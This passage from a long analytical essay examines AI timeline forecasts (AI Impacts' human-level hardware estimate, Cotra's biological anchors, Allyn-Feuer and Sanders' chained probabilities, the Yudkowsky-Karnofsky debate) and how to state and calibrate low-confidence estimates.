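| 90% intervals | 12% | 83% | 5% |
| 80% intervals | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| 50% intervals | 32% | 47% | 21% |

Every row uses the same endpoints, but the chance that the event has already happened ranges from about one in eight to one in three. The bottom row is very close to the published forecast, although it uses only the narrow brain estimates. A forecaster who thought each range was as likely to miss the true value as to contain it could have reached almost the same answer as AI Impacts without considering any wider estimates.

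Forecasters can make the coverage level clear by writing "90% interval" beside each input. They should also say where that level came from. If a range simply spans the lowest and highest published figures, someone still has to judge whether it can be treated as a 90% interval.

### The same calculation with newer prices

At the end of 2025, $2.6 million bought about 100 H100s or 60 GB300s. Either set has a combined peak speed of 1.0 to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, well inside the range that AI Impacts gives for the brain.

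A range for the new *C* should allow for chips that run below their peak speed and for buyers who pay different prices. A reasonable 90% interval is 2 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. The lower end corresponds to an H100 at about half its peak speed. The upper end corresponds to Google's TPU v6e at its peak speed, which Epoch AI puts at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 2.2 × 10¹¹ operations on 16-bit numbers. Few buyers could match that figure, because it reflects Google's own costs. The interval covers the chips alone, as the 2017 range did for graphics cards, and leaves the wage at $100 despite inflation.

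The midpoint of *C* is now higher than the midpoint of *H*. If both ranges are 90% intervals, the chance that human-level hardware had arrived by the end of 2025 is 79%, compared with 12% in 2017. If both are 50% intervals, the 2025 chance is 63%.

For later dates, the forecaster also needs a price trend. The table uses the forecast that Farmer and Lafond's method gives for AI chips, which is a median improvement of 68-fold from 2025 to 2040 with a standard deviation of 0.74 orders of magnitude. The last row replaces the brain ranges with the illustrative mixture of three brain models, in which the most demanding model has a weight of 15%.

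| Brain estimate | By the end of 2025 | 2026 to 2040 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range, 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Full range, 10^13.5 to 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 28% | 20% | 52% |
| 60/40 weighted average of the two ranges | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Mixture of three brain models | 85% | 1% | 14% |

With the 60/40 weights, the probability that the hardware has already arrived rises from 30% in the 2017 forecast to 59%. The probability that it is still to come but arrives by 2040 falls from 45% to 20%. The probability of a later arrival falls only from 25% to 21%, because much cheaper computing makes little difference if a brain does 10²³ FLOP/s.

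The mixture puts almost no probability on dates between 2026 and 2040. If either of the two less demanding models is right, affordable hardware has almost certainly passed the threshold already. If the most demanding one is right, a 68-fold improvement would still leave affordable hardware about 100 times short. Overall, the forecaster is 85% sure that the threshold has been passed and fairly sure that, if it hasn't, it won't be for a long time. A median date with a range on either side would describe this belief very badly.

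Comparing the variances on the logarithmic scale shows which input contributes most of the spread. With the narrow ranges of 2017, uncertainty about the brain accounted for 36% of the variance in *H* / *C*, and uncertainty about current prices for 64%. With the new price range, the brain's share is 70%, and with either the full range or the mixture it is about 99%. Future price growth also matters for the 2040 probabilities. With the narrow brain range it is the largest source of uncertainty by then, but it hardly affects the chance of arrival by 2040, which is already 99%. A forecaster with time to improve one input should therefore work on the brain estimate.

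The variances don't reveal errors in the forecaster's definitions of the inputs, and the definition of a FLOP/s strongly affects this forecast. Our World in Data measures price-performance with 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits, to compare old and new hardware consistently. At that precision, the H100 and the GB300 are both slightly below the midpoint of the 2017 range for *C*, and a rerun with that range would leave the chance that human-level hardware has already arrived at 12%. The increase from 12% to 79% comes almost entirely from counting operations on shorter numbers.

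### Putting the distribution on training computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model with a similar structure to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Her "biological anchors" are estimates of how much computation it would take to train such a system, most of them derived from biology. One uses the computing power of a human brain, and another adds up the computation in every animal brain over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution.

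Training computation is a total number of operations, whereas FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform that many in about three years.

Cotra's model compares the requirement with what developers can afford each year:

> Dollars spent on one training run × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ operations required

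Her budget is whatever a developer will pay for one training run, so she had to forecast spending, while AI Impacts could use a wage as a fixed budget. She also had to forecast algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result from fewer operations. Human-level hardware is easier to forecast because its definition leaves out algorithms.

Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on the same blog in February 2026, concludes that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. It draws on John Crox's comparison of Epoch's data with her assumptions and those of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. In the two models, computing power,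 adjusted for better algorithms, grew about 3.6-fold a year, while Crox put the actual growth at 10.7-fold.

The larger the gap, the more a difference in growth rates changes the arrival date. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years, compared with about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Davidson's version had a median of 2043, and when Crox put Epoch's numbers into it, the date moved to 2030.

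The error came mainly from one input. Cotra started from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, equivalent to a gain of 68% a year. She used roughly 30% because she expected slower progress on a transformative system, since researchers can't directly optimise for a task nobody has achieved. Epoch's data suggest 200% a year. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and the image task was an easy one by then.

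Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component. But this warning didn't affect the width of her distribution, because she had entered the growth of algorithmic efficiency as a single value, and a Monte Carlo calculation reflects uncertainty only in the inputs that the forecaster allows to vary. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, argued that using a single value probably made the model overconfident, and made the same point about the halving time of computing prices. Cotra's training requirement covered many orders of magnitude, but as Astral Codex Ten notes, the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

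The anchors that attracted the most ridicule mattered much less than the growth rates. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the one based on a human brain and tasks lasting hours to days would barely change the model's central estimate. A forecaster can test how much each input matters by removing each anchor in turn, then doubling and halving each growth rate. Cotra gave readers a tool for changing the inputs, but they had to think of trying a growth rate of 200% a year themselves.

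### Cotra's later update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own credences away from the model's results, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from about 2050 to 2040. She had broadened what she counted as transformative, come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and been surprised by how fast AI progressed. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from the broader definition, which changed the event she was forecasting.

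Cotra also said that her 2020 probabilities had varied considerably and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day or with another framing. Few forecasters report this variation, though it would be easy to measure by asking the same person again a month later without showing them their first answers.

Cotra's list included a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, which leaves only five percentage points for the four years to 2030, or 1.25 a year, compared with 3.3 a year over the next six years. In a comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader who had graphed the numbers called this dip unjustified and found that 5% by 2026 gave a more sensible curve. The reader also calculated that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, the probability of it arriving by 2040 would be (50 − 35) / (100 − 35), or 23%, which seemed high.

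The same conversion is useful for the hardware forecast. Anyone who was certain in 2017 that human-level hardware had not yet arrived, but otherwise accepted the forecast, should have given the hardware a 64% chance (45 / 70) of arriving by 2040, which looks much more optimistic than the published 45%.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Some forecasters divide the event into steps instead of calculating a date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that must all happen by 2043 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to transform the world. It estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. The estimates range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%.

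The lowest probability, 16%, is for computing cheap enough to run an AGI for less than $25 an hour. This step resembles human-level hardware, but it also counts software that uses computation more efficiently than a brain does. Its price threshold is a quarter of the wage AI Impacts used. The 16-bit prices and narrow brain range above give a 39% chance that hardware had met the $25 threshold by the end of 2025. One critic understood Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to be assuming 1 to 10 million operations for each signal through a synapse, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. A difference that large would easily account for their lower probability.

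Even if the hardware step were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%. The total is so low mainly because there are ten steps. Ten probabilities of 58% multiply to about 0.4%, while ten of 80% multiply to 11%, so a moderate error in the same direction at every step changes the total by a factor of about 25.

In the comments on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the critic objected that the chain is "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it requires success at every step when success at one could make up for failure at another. The critic compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its mean. Multiplying the chances that each quantity is above its own mean gives 1/2⁵, or 3%, but the true answer is 50%, because high values can offset low ones.

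The hardware calculation has this structure, since cheap enough hardware makes up for a high computing requirement. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 had required *H* to be below 8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar and *C* to be above it. On the 90% reading, the chances of these are 16% and 24%, which multiply to 4%. The actual chance that *H* was below *C* was 12%, so splitting the question into two steps would have lost two thirds of the probability by leaving out the cases where *H* was below *C* but both were above or both were below that value.

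Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the comparison misrepresents their method, because they multiply conditional probabilities rather than unconditional ones. Another commenter had argued that cheap AGI and a massive increase in chip production tend to occur together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, and said that their 46% estimate for chip production is conditional on success at the earlier steps and would otherwise be much lower.

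This answers the objection about correlation, at least in principle, because conditional probabilities multiply to the chance that all ten steps succeed. But it doesn't show that all ten are necessary, which was the critic's main point. The critic withdrew part of that point, acknowledging that the hardware step allows for software far more efficient than the brain.

Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate. By the fifth step, the forecaster has to imagine that four things they thought doubtful have all happened, which would probably mean their general view of AI progress was too pessimistic. People tend to adjust too little for this, so their later probabilities are too low. Timing causes a similar problem in the steps about wars and other disruptions. If the technical steps succeed only just before 2043, little time remains for a war to disrupt the result.

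Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that long chains carry this risk. They describe their component forecasts as quite uncertain, and say that this uncertainty is why the product is so small. That is a good reason to be wary of the method when the inputs are poor. A forecaster who is unsure about every step in a chain of ten ends up 99.6% sure that the event won't happen, whereas in a Monte Carlo calculation, less certainty about the inputs gives a wider spread of dates. In the 2017 example, it raised the chance of both a past and a late arrival.

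## Why forecasters say they are not confident

AI Impacts added "We are not confident about these estimates" to its forecast of human-level hardware, and Carlsmith wrote that his brain figures "should be held lightly". A reader could respond to either remark by widening the distribution, shifting it, or leaving it unchanged. The right response depends on what the forecaster doubts, and the two publications give several different reasons for doubt.

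### Doubts that widen the distribution

AI Impacts says the breadth of its date range doesn't "necessarily mean a lot", partly because the input ranges were "non-specific to begin with". The input ranges lack a coverage level (the probability that a range contains the true value), but the forecaster can supply one. A forecaster who can't choose between 90%, 80% and 50% can average the three resulting chances that the hardware had already arrived in 2017 (12%, 18% and 32%) and report 21%. The forecast then needs no separate disclaimer about vague inputs. Vague inputs also don't always call for a wider result, because a range built from the most extreme endpoints is already too wide.

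The brain figure raises a harder problem, which is whether the method behind it is reliable. AI Impacts notes that its range of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s "does not represent our uncertainty about this method's reliability". A spike might carry more information than a followed link in the TEPS benchmark, although one AI Impacts author expected the difference to be less than about a factor of two. If prices fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a factor of two moves the date by three to five years. The conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s counts about 600 operations per spike. Using Carlsmith's 1 to 100 instead would have a much larger effect, bringing the date forward by 8 to 44 years.

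The distribution should include a doubt this large, and AI Impacts included some of it by giving 40% of the weight to a much wider set of brain estimates. In the reconstruction of its forecast, that lowers the chance of arrival by 2040 from 95% to 72%. A reader who widens the published forecast because of the warning about the method is therefore counting part of the same doubt twice. AI Impacts could have prevented this by saying which doubts its probabilities already include.

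Carlsmith's main reason for caution is that "the science here is very far from settled". Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons at once, and they don't know what task most of the brain's circuits perform. Better recordings may not be enough. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how it processes information.

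When the science is unsettled, a forecaster should spread the weight more evenly over the rival models of the brain and still give a number. Carlsmith separates how to do neuroscience from how to bet now on where it will lead. A forecaster has to give a simple model some probability today, even though a neuroscientist can wait for proof that the model is good enough.

Carlsmith also notes that researchers have questioned how reliable published neuroscience is in general. He calls this an additional source of uncertainty but does not try to allow for it, so anyone who reuses his ranges has reason to widen them somewhat.

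### Doubts that move the distribution

Carlsmith's choice of experts plausibly favoured low estimates of the computation needed to match the brain, so the correction should shift probability toward higher estimates rather than widen the distribution on both sides. For example, moving ten percentage points of weight in the illustrative brain mixture from the spike calculation to the seven-layer network lowers the chance that human-level hardware had arrived by the end of 2025 from 85% to 75%, and raises the chance of a date after 2040 from 14% to 23%.

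Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, but he formed that opinion partly by talking to the same experts, so it may not cancel the correction.

Uncertainty about the price trend can also be greater in one direction. In 2015, AI Impacts expected brain-level TEPS to become affordable in about seven to thirteen years, but was "fairly unsure of the growth rate of TEPS". Its calculation assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years. At the slower pace that the group later measured for FLOP/s, the same calculation gives 17 to 52 years. Four years was the fast end of the range in the 2017 forecast, so an error in the assumed rate was more likely to make the predicted date too early than too late. A forecaster can assign slower growth its own probability, as with the possible stall in chip prices.

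A related worry among AI forecasters is that the inputs to AI progress will soon grow more slowly. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues see a significant chance of this, because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Hardware forecasters should not simply copy this worry, because these limits can affect the price of computing in different ways. Scarce chips or energy would keep computing expensive, whereas a fall in investment would reduce how much computing companies buy but might well make each chip cheaper.

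Some doubts are about factors the calculation leaves out, such as memory and bandwidth. Carlsmith's figures assume a computer has enough of both to use all its FLOP/s. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. If memory is the bottleneck, a forecast based only on FLOP/s gives too early a date.

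AI Impacts mentions an omission with the opposite effect. Dates based on general-purpose computers would be too late if engineers designed special chips for AI. They have since designed such chips, and a forecast that starts from the 2025 prices of AI chips already includes much of the gain, so it would be a mistake to keep correcting for it.

### Doubts that no probability expresses

AI Impacts defines human-level hardware by the number of computations a brain performs "under some natural interpretation of the brain as performing computations". Carlsmith doubts that any speed is uniquely "equivalent" to the brain.

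When forecasters are unsure what counts as matching a brain, it is better to choose one definition, or give a separate forecast for each, than to widen the distribution. At the end of 2025, $2.6 million bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That was probably enough if matching a brain means doing the same tasks, but it was eight orders of magnitude too little if it means simulating the chemistry inside the cells, which takes about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. A forecaster who averages the two gets a probability for neither event, and no discovery about the brain could show which definition was correct.

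Carlsmith also says that he is not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. He reports intuitions and unverified claims from the people he consulted, and he discusses some unpublished papers. Readers need these facts about him to decide how much weight to give his estimate compared with other forecasters'. The facts matter less than they would in a field where specialists agreed, because by his account neuroscientists have no consensus that he could have deferred to.

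### What a disclaimer adds to a credence

One objection to all such disclaimers is that a well-made credence already includes all of the forecaster's doubts. Someone whose credence is 30% should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If doubts about the method make them unwilling to pay more than 25 cents, their credence is 25%, and they should report that instead. On this view, adding "but I am not confident" to "30%" gives the reader no further information.

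The disclaimer indicates how far the probability may move as new evidence comes in. Forecasters call a probability resilient if it is unlikely to move much. Someone who gives a 30% chance that a ten-sided die will land on one of three chosen faces won't change their mind until the die lands. The hardware forecast is much less stable. In the reconstruction, the 72% chance of arrival by 2040 would rise to 95% if the narrow brain estimates proved right and fall to 38% if the wide ones did. Two people who assign the same probability should accept the same bets today, but the one who expects to learn more has a better reason to pay for research or postpone an irreversible decision.

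Under this reply, the disclaimer has only limited use. In the hardware example, the forecast of 72% has a 60% chance of rising 23 points and a 40% chance of falling 34, so the expected changes roughly cancel. The forecaster's uncertainty about the 72% therefore gives a reader no reason to raise or lower it. If the forecaster thinks the reader should adjust it, the published number is wrong.

The objection also applies only to a number that is someone's actual credence. Cotra said her model estimated when people could afford enough computation to build transformative AI in one particular way. She expected its probabilities for transformative AI to be too high in the very short term, when data or testing might hold developers back, and too low in the long term, when people would probably have found another way to build it. A model's output needs such a warning until someone has adjusted it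 for what the model leaves out.

### Doubt about the method needs a fallback

Lifland's version of the AI Futures model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062 for the date when AI can fully automate coding. His own forecast puts the median less than two years later, in mid-2032, and the 90th percentile 23 years later, in 2085. He chose later dates mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes, and also because a shortage of training data might slow progress.

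He had some evidence for moving the date later. The previous version of the model had put a similar milestone in December 2028, while his instinct had been to say 2030. By late 2025, he thought 2030 looked better. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

In general, including doubt about a method means taking a weighted average, where *w* is the credence that the method works:

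> P(by 2040) = *w* × P(by 2040 if the method works) + (1 − *w*) × P(by 2040 if it doesn't)

The difficult term is the probability the forecaster would give without the calculation. Suppose the calculation gives 75% and the forecaster is 80% sure that it is sound. If they would otherwise have said 50%, the result is 70%. If they would otherwise have said 90%, it is 78%. Doubting the method can therefore raise or lower the probability.

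Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that doubt need not make a forecast later, though people often assume it must. The essay is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and imaginary opponents. One of them, Humbali, argues that anyone who might be wrong about an early date should spread their probability more widely, which pushes the median later. Yudkowsky asks him about a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. It is spread more widely than any ordinary forecast, but it implies about 99% confidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali concedes that this sounds overconfident.

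Humbali then falls back on the forecast he already favoured, a median 30 years away, which he considers the most uncertain position anyone could hold. Yudkowsky has no reason to treat that forecast as neutral, particularly if he thinks the reasoning behind it is bad. He does move his own dates a little later, because events have tended to take longer than he expected. Like Lifland's, this adjustment is based on a record of past errors.

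The errors do not always run in that direction. Cotra leaned towards slower improvement when she estimated algorithmic progress, and the actual improvement was much faster.

### Yudkowsky's case against brain-based dates

Yudkowsky's main objection goes further than these disclaimers. He argues that estimates of the brain's computing power are of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, so widening the uncertainty range of a forecast based on them can't fix it.

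In his account, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, can't measure the second well, and know almost nothing about the third. As knowledge grows, the computing required falls, and AGI arrives when the falling requirement meets the rising supply. An estimate of the brain's computing power describes what evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's. Forecasters can't use it to work out how much computing engineers would need at a given level of knowledge, or how quickly that amount falls as knowledge grows.

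Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. People can see that this comparison is useless because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how brains compute, or how the first AGI will.

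Yudkowsky's dialogue describes a similar history, in which each new forecast corrected the quantity of computation used in the last one but kept the method. In 1988 Moravec expected AGI in about 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate for the brain. A later forecaster pointed out that Moravec had ignored the computation needed to design a mind, and substituted the computation in all of evolution, about 10⁴³ operations. Cotra replaced evolution with the training of a brain-sized neural network. Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits it, with a median of about 2050.

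Yudkowsky doesn't accept wide intervals as a defence of a forecast. He argues that Moravec could have considered many estimates of the brain's computing power and still been wrong, because the mistake was inferring a date from any of them. He also suspects that a long report full of caveats and alternative calculations makes readers trust the result more. In his view, uncertainty as wide as Cotra's should have led her to throw out the model.

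This argument does little to weaken a forecast of hardware alone. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second by 2010, and Yudkowsky notes that they did so in 2008. Yudkowsky objects to inferring when AI will arrive from when the hardware will. AI Impacts makes this kind of inference when it concludes from its hardware dates that human-level AI is likely to come sooner than one might otherwise have thought.

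### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with much of the criticism. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he says that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training in Cotra's model, and he accepts that the model ignores factors that are sure to matter. He values the model because it provides a soft upper bound on the arrival date. If an extremely wasteful method would work and becomes affordable by some year, then somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI by then, either with that method or with a cheaper one.

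Cotra projects that developers in 2060 could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation per attempt. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that phrase as 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. For each date, he also says which probabilities he could understand someone else holding.

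| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Probabilities he finds understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The upper bound holds only if the wasteful method would work, and the real disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky is about whether it would. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He expected a system with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that something not far from that design was a strong contender, especially with decades for people to improve it.

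Yudkowsky imagines opponents asking how he can call Cotra's dates predictably too late and also deny that they are an upper bound. He concedes that the complaint is partly fair and separates the two claims. He considers the brain-based estimate nearly uninformative, and he believes for other reasons that the dates are too late.

Karnofsky also thinks past forecasts fit Platt's law only loosely. His own median after reading Cotra's report was 40 years away, while several others who had used it had medians of 15 years or less. He considers Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive, because most people at the time would have said that such machines were nowhere in sight. But he concedes that the report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. It is most useful to those who start out not expecting AI for a very long time.

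### How the dispute looked by 2026

By early 2026 each side had been right about something. Astral Codex Ten observes that no new paradigm had overturned Cotra's framework. More computation had kept producing better systems, and AI could do tasks that take people hours. The largest change was the arrival in 2024 of models that do extra computation while answering, but the essay considers this too small to be the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. This supports Karnofsky's view that something like the existing method could go much further.

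The same essay calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates "basically on the mark". He had expected AGI before the 2050s because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better, and deep learning did seem to be paying off quickly. Nobody had built AGI yet, so the essay could only judge his view against the forecasts of 2026, which mostly ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

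*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits brain-based forecasting with a "surprisingly good track record". Its main examples are Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. These forecasts look better than what most of their contemporaries would have said, but they are a favourable sample. I. J. Good also started from the size of the brain, and his predicted range ended in 2003. Moravec's first date, 2010, has also passed, and by 1999 he had already moved it to 2040. With so few forecasts and no outcome yet, this record can't show that the method works, but it does make the claim of "almost no information" harder to defend.

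Lifland and his colleagues have nevertheless stopped using the brain to estimate what AGI requires. They instead extrapolate the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, which they consider better evidence. Yudkowsky would presumably prefer this, since it measures the systems people are building. No such trend existed for most of the time that people have made brain-based forecasts.

Karnofsky's lower limit seems to have held up better than his upper one. He found it hard to see how anyone could give transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036, but anyone whose median now falls in the late 2020s does. Few people who follow the subject would now go below his lower limit of 25% by 2060. We would expect this if brain estimates show how much computing is enough but not how much is necessary. A date for human-level hardware therefore gives more reason to doubt that human-level AI is a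 century away than to doubt that it is five years away.

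## Choosing how to state a low-confidence estimate

AI Impacts stated its 2017 forecast as three probabilities and a warning. It could have given a range of years, a curve or a sentence in plain words instead. The choice of format matters most when the evidence is poor, because the distribution is then wide and often lopsided, and some formats don't show its shape.

### One forecast in six forms

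The table states the AI Impacts forecast in six forms. The published probabilities fix only two points on the curve, so the range, percentiles, curve and separate results come from the reconstruction with two bell curves. That reconstruction gives 72% by 2040 instead of the published 75%.

| Form | The 2017 forecast in that form |
|---|---|
| Range | 2006 to 2078 (80% interval) |
| Three percentiles | 10th: 2006; 50th: 2026; 90th: 2078 |
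| Probabilities by given years | 30% by the end of 2017, 75% by 2040 |
| Cumulative curve | 29% by 2018, 46% by 2025, 58% by 2030, 72% by 2040, 83% by 2060, 96% by 2100 |
| One result per assumption | 95% by 2040 with narrow brain estimates, 38% with wide ones |
| Words | It will probably arrive by 2040 and may have arrived already |

The range is the shortest way to give the estimate in numbers, but it misleads readers who assume that the best guess lies in the middle. The middle of 2006 to 2078 is 2042, while the reconstruction's median is 2026. Reporting the median as well corrects this. Percentiles still suit this event poorly because it may already have happened. The 10th percentile is a past date that nobody in 2017 could act on, and readers can't tell from the percentiles how likely it is that the hardware already existed.

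A forecaster can give the probability that human-level AI hardware will arrive by each of several years, and can choose years that matter to a decision, such as the last year of a research programme. But the reader has to guess the probabilities for the years in between.

A curve fills in the years between the points a forecaster has judged. In the reconstruction, it rises 37 percentage points in the 17 years to 2035 and only 29 in the following 65, because most of the later probability comes from the wide brain estimates. But a smooth curve looks as if someone had considered every year on it, so a forecaster who draws one should mark the few points that were judged.

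Giving one result per assumption shows why the forecast is uncertain and lets readers with a firm opinion about the brain pick the result that fits their view. Other readers also need to know how much weight the forecaster gives each assumption.

Estimates given in words are easy to read, but the writer and the reader may have different probabilities in mind. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* gives the example of an adviser who wrote that the American plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. He later said he had meant 25%, but President Kennedy had taken the phrase more favourably and approved the plan.

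### Increments and cumulative probabilities

Numbers can mislead too. AI Impacts gives "a 45% chance it occurs by 2040", which looks like a cumulative probability. It is actually an increment that covers only the years after December 2017. The reader can tell because the three published numbers add up to 100%:

> P(by the end of 2017) = 30%
>
> P(by 2040) = 30% + 45% = 75%
>
> P(later or never) = 25%

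On this reading, the probability rises 45 points in 22 years, and a straight line puts the median around 2028. Someone who takes the 45% as cumulative sees it rise only 15 points over the same period, and extending that line puts the median in about 2047. After adding the 25% for later dates, they would also have 30% unaccounted for, and might conclude that AI Impacts thinks the hardware may never arrive.

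The straight line is only a convenience. The reconstruction has an earlier median because its curve climbs fastest in the early 2020s. If forecasters have a median in mind, they should publish it. They should also write "by the end of 2040" or "before 2040", since a one-year difference changes the probability by about two percentage points here.

### When a range stops informing

In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that hardware to match the brain's arithmetic cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour. At the top price, a year of use would cost about $6 quadrillion, roughly 80 times the output of the world economy at the time. Both $1 million and $700 billion an hour are far too much to pay to replace a worker who earns $100 an hour, so most of the range is of no use to anyone wondering whether a machine could replace that worker. The range also includes $100, so it leaves open whether the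 hardware was already affordable.

The range for the brain's communication, $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, lies entirely above the wage, which is enough to answer the question. This would still be true if the upper end were $700 billion. A wide range can therefore be informative if it lies entirely on one side of the value the reader cares about.

When that value is inside the range, the forecaster can help by giving the probability on each side of it. If the range from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour were a 90% interval for a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that matching the brain's arithmetic cost less than $100 an hour would be about one in eight. AI Impacts gave neither a coverage level nor the shape of the distribution, so readers can't calculate that chance.

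Grace had the same problem with dates. She used five estimates of the brain's computing power to calculate when equivalent hardware would cost less than a human paid $100 an hour, assuming that hardware prices fall tenfold every four years.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Cheaper than the human from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
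| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical activity | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Grace concluded that the date lies somewhere in a "half-century long haze" that the world had already entered. That summary is honest, but many people would have guessed as much without the calculation. The five separate dates are more useful because someone who later learns that a brain's abilities depend on the chemistry inside its cells can cross out the first four rows.

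The rows don't show how likely each estimate is. One of the five dates had passed by 2015, but that doesn't imply a 20% chance that the hardware had arrived, because the five estimates may not be equally credible. The haze also leaves out uncertainty about prices. If prices fall tenfold every ten years instead of every four, the last date moves from 2055 to 2115.

### Accuracy and informativeness

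Readers dislike wide ranges, even when they contain the correct answer. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. One question, which they describe in a later paper, asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. After learning that the correct answer was 159, about 90% of participants preferred the estimate "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", although only the second range contained the answer.

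This preference is more reasonable than it sounds, because the narrow range gave a slightly better single best guess. Its midpoint, 145, is 14 away from the truth, while the wide range's midpoint, 175, is 16 away. The narrow range was also far more specific.

Yaniv and Foster explain such preferences as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, both of which readers want. They measure accuracy by dividing the distance between the truth and the range's midpoint by the range's width. Widening a range makes it more accurate by this measure but less informative, so the most popular estimate is usually somewhere between the safest and the most precise.

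People who produce estimates seem to make the same trade-off. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in conversation, choosing from scales that ran from very coarse to exact. The second gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error.

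| Method | Ranges that contained the true answer |
|---|---|
| Choice of scales | 55% |
| 95% intervals | 43% |
| Best guess, plus or minus an error | 45% |

Asking people for 95% coverage did not produce significantly wider ranges than the other two methods. To contain the truth 95% of the time, the typical person in that group would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide, and even the best calibrated person would have had to make them five times as wide. If someone estimated the US population at 200 to 260 million, widening that range 17-fold would make it run from minus 280 million to 740 million, which nobody would offer as an answer.

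Experts can also give intervals that are too narrow. Yaniv and Foster cite a study in which business managers gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries, and only 38% to 58% of the intervals contained the true value.

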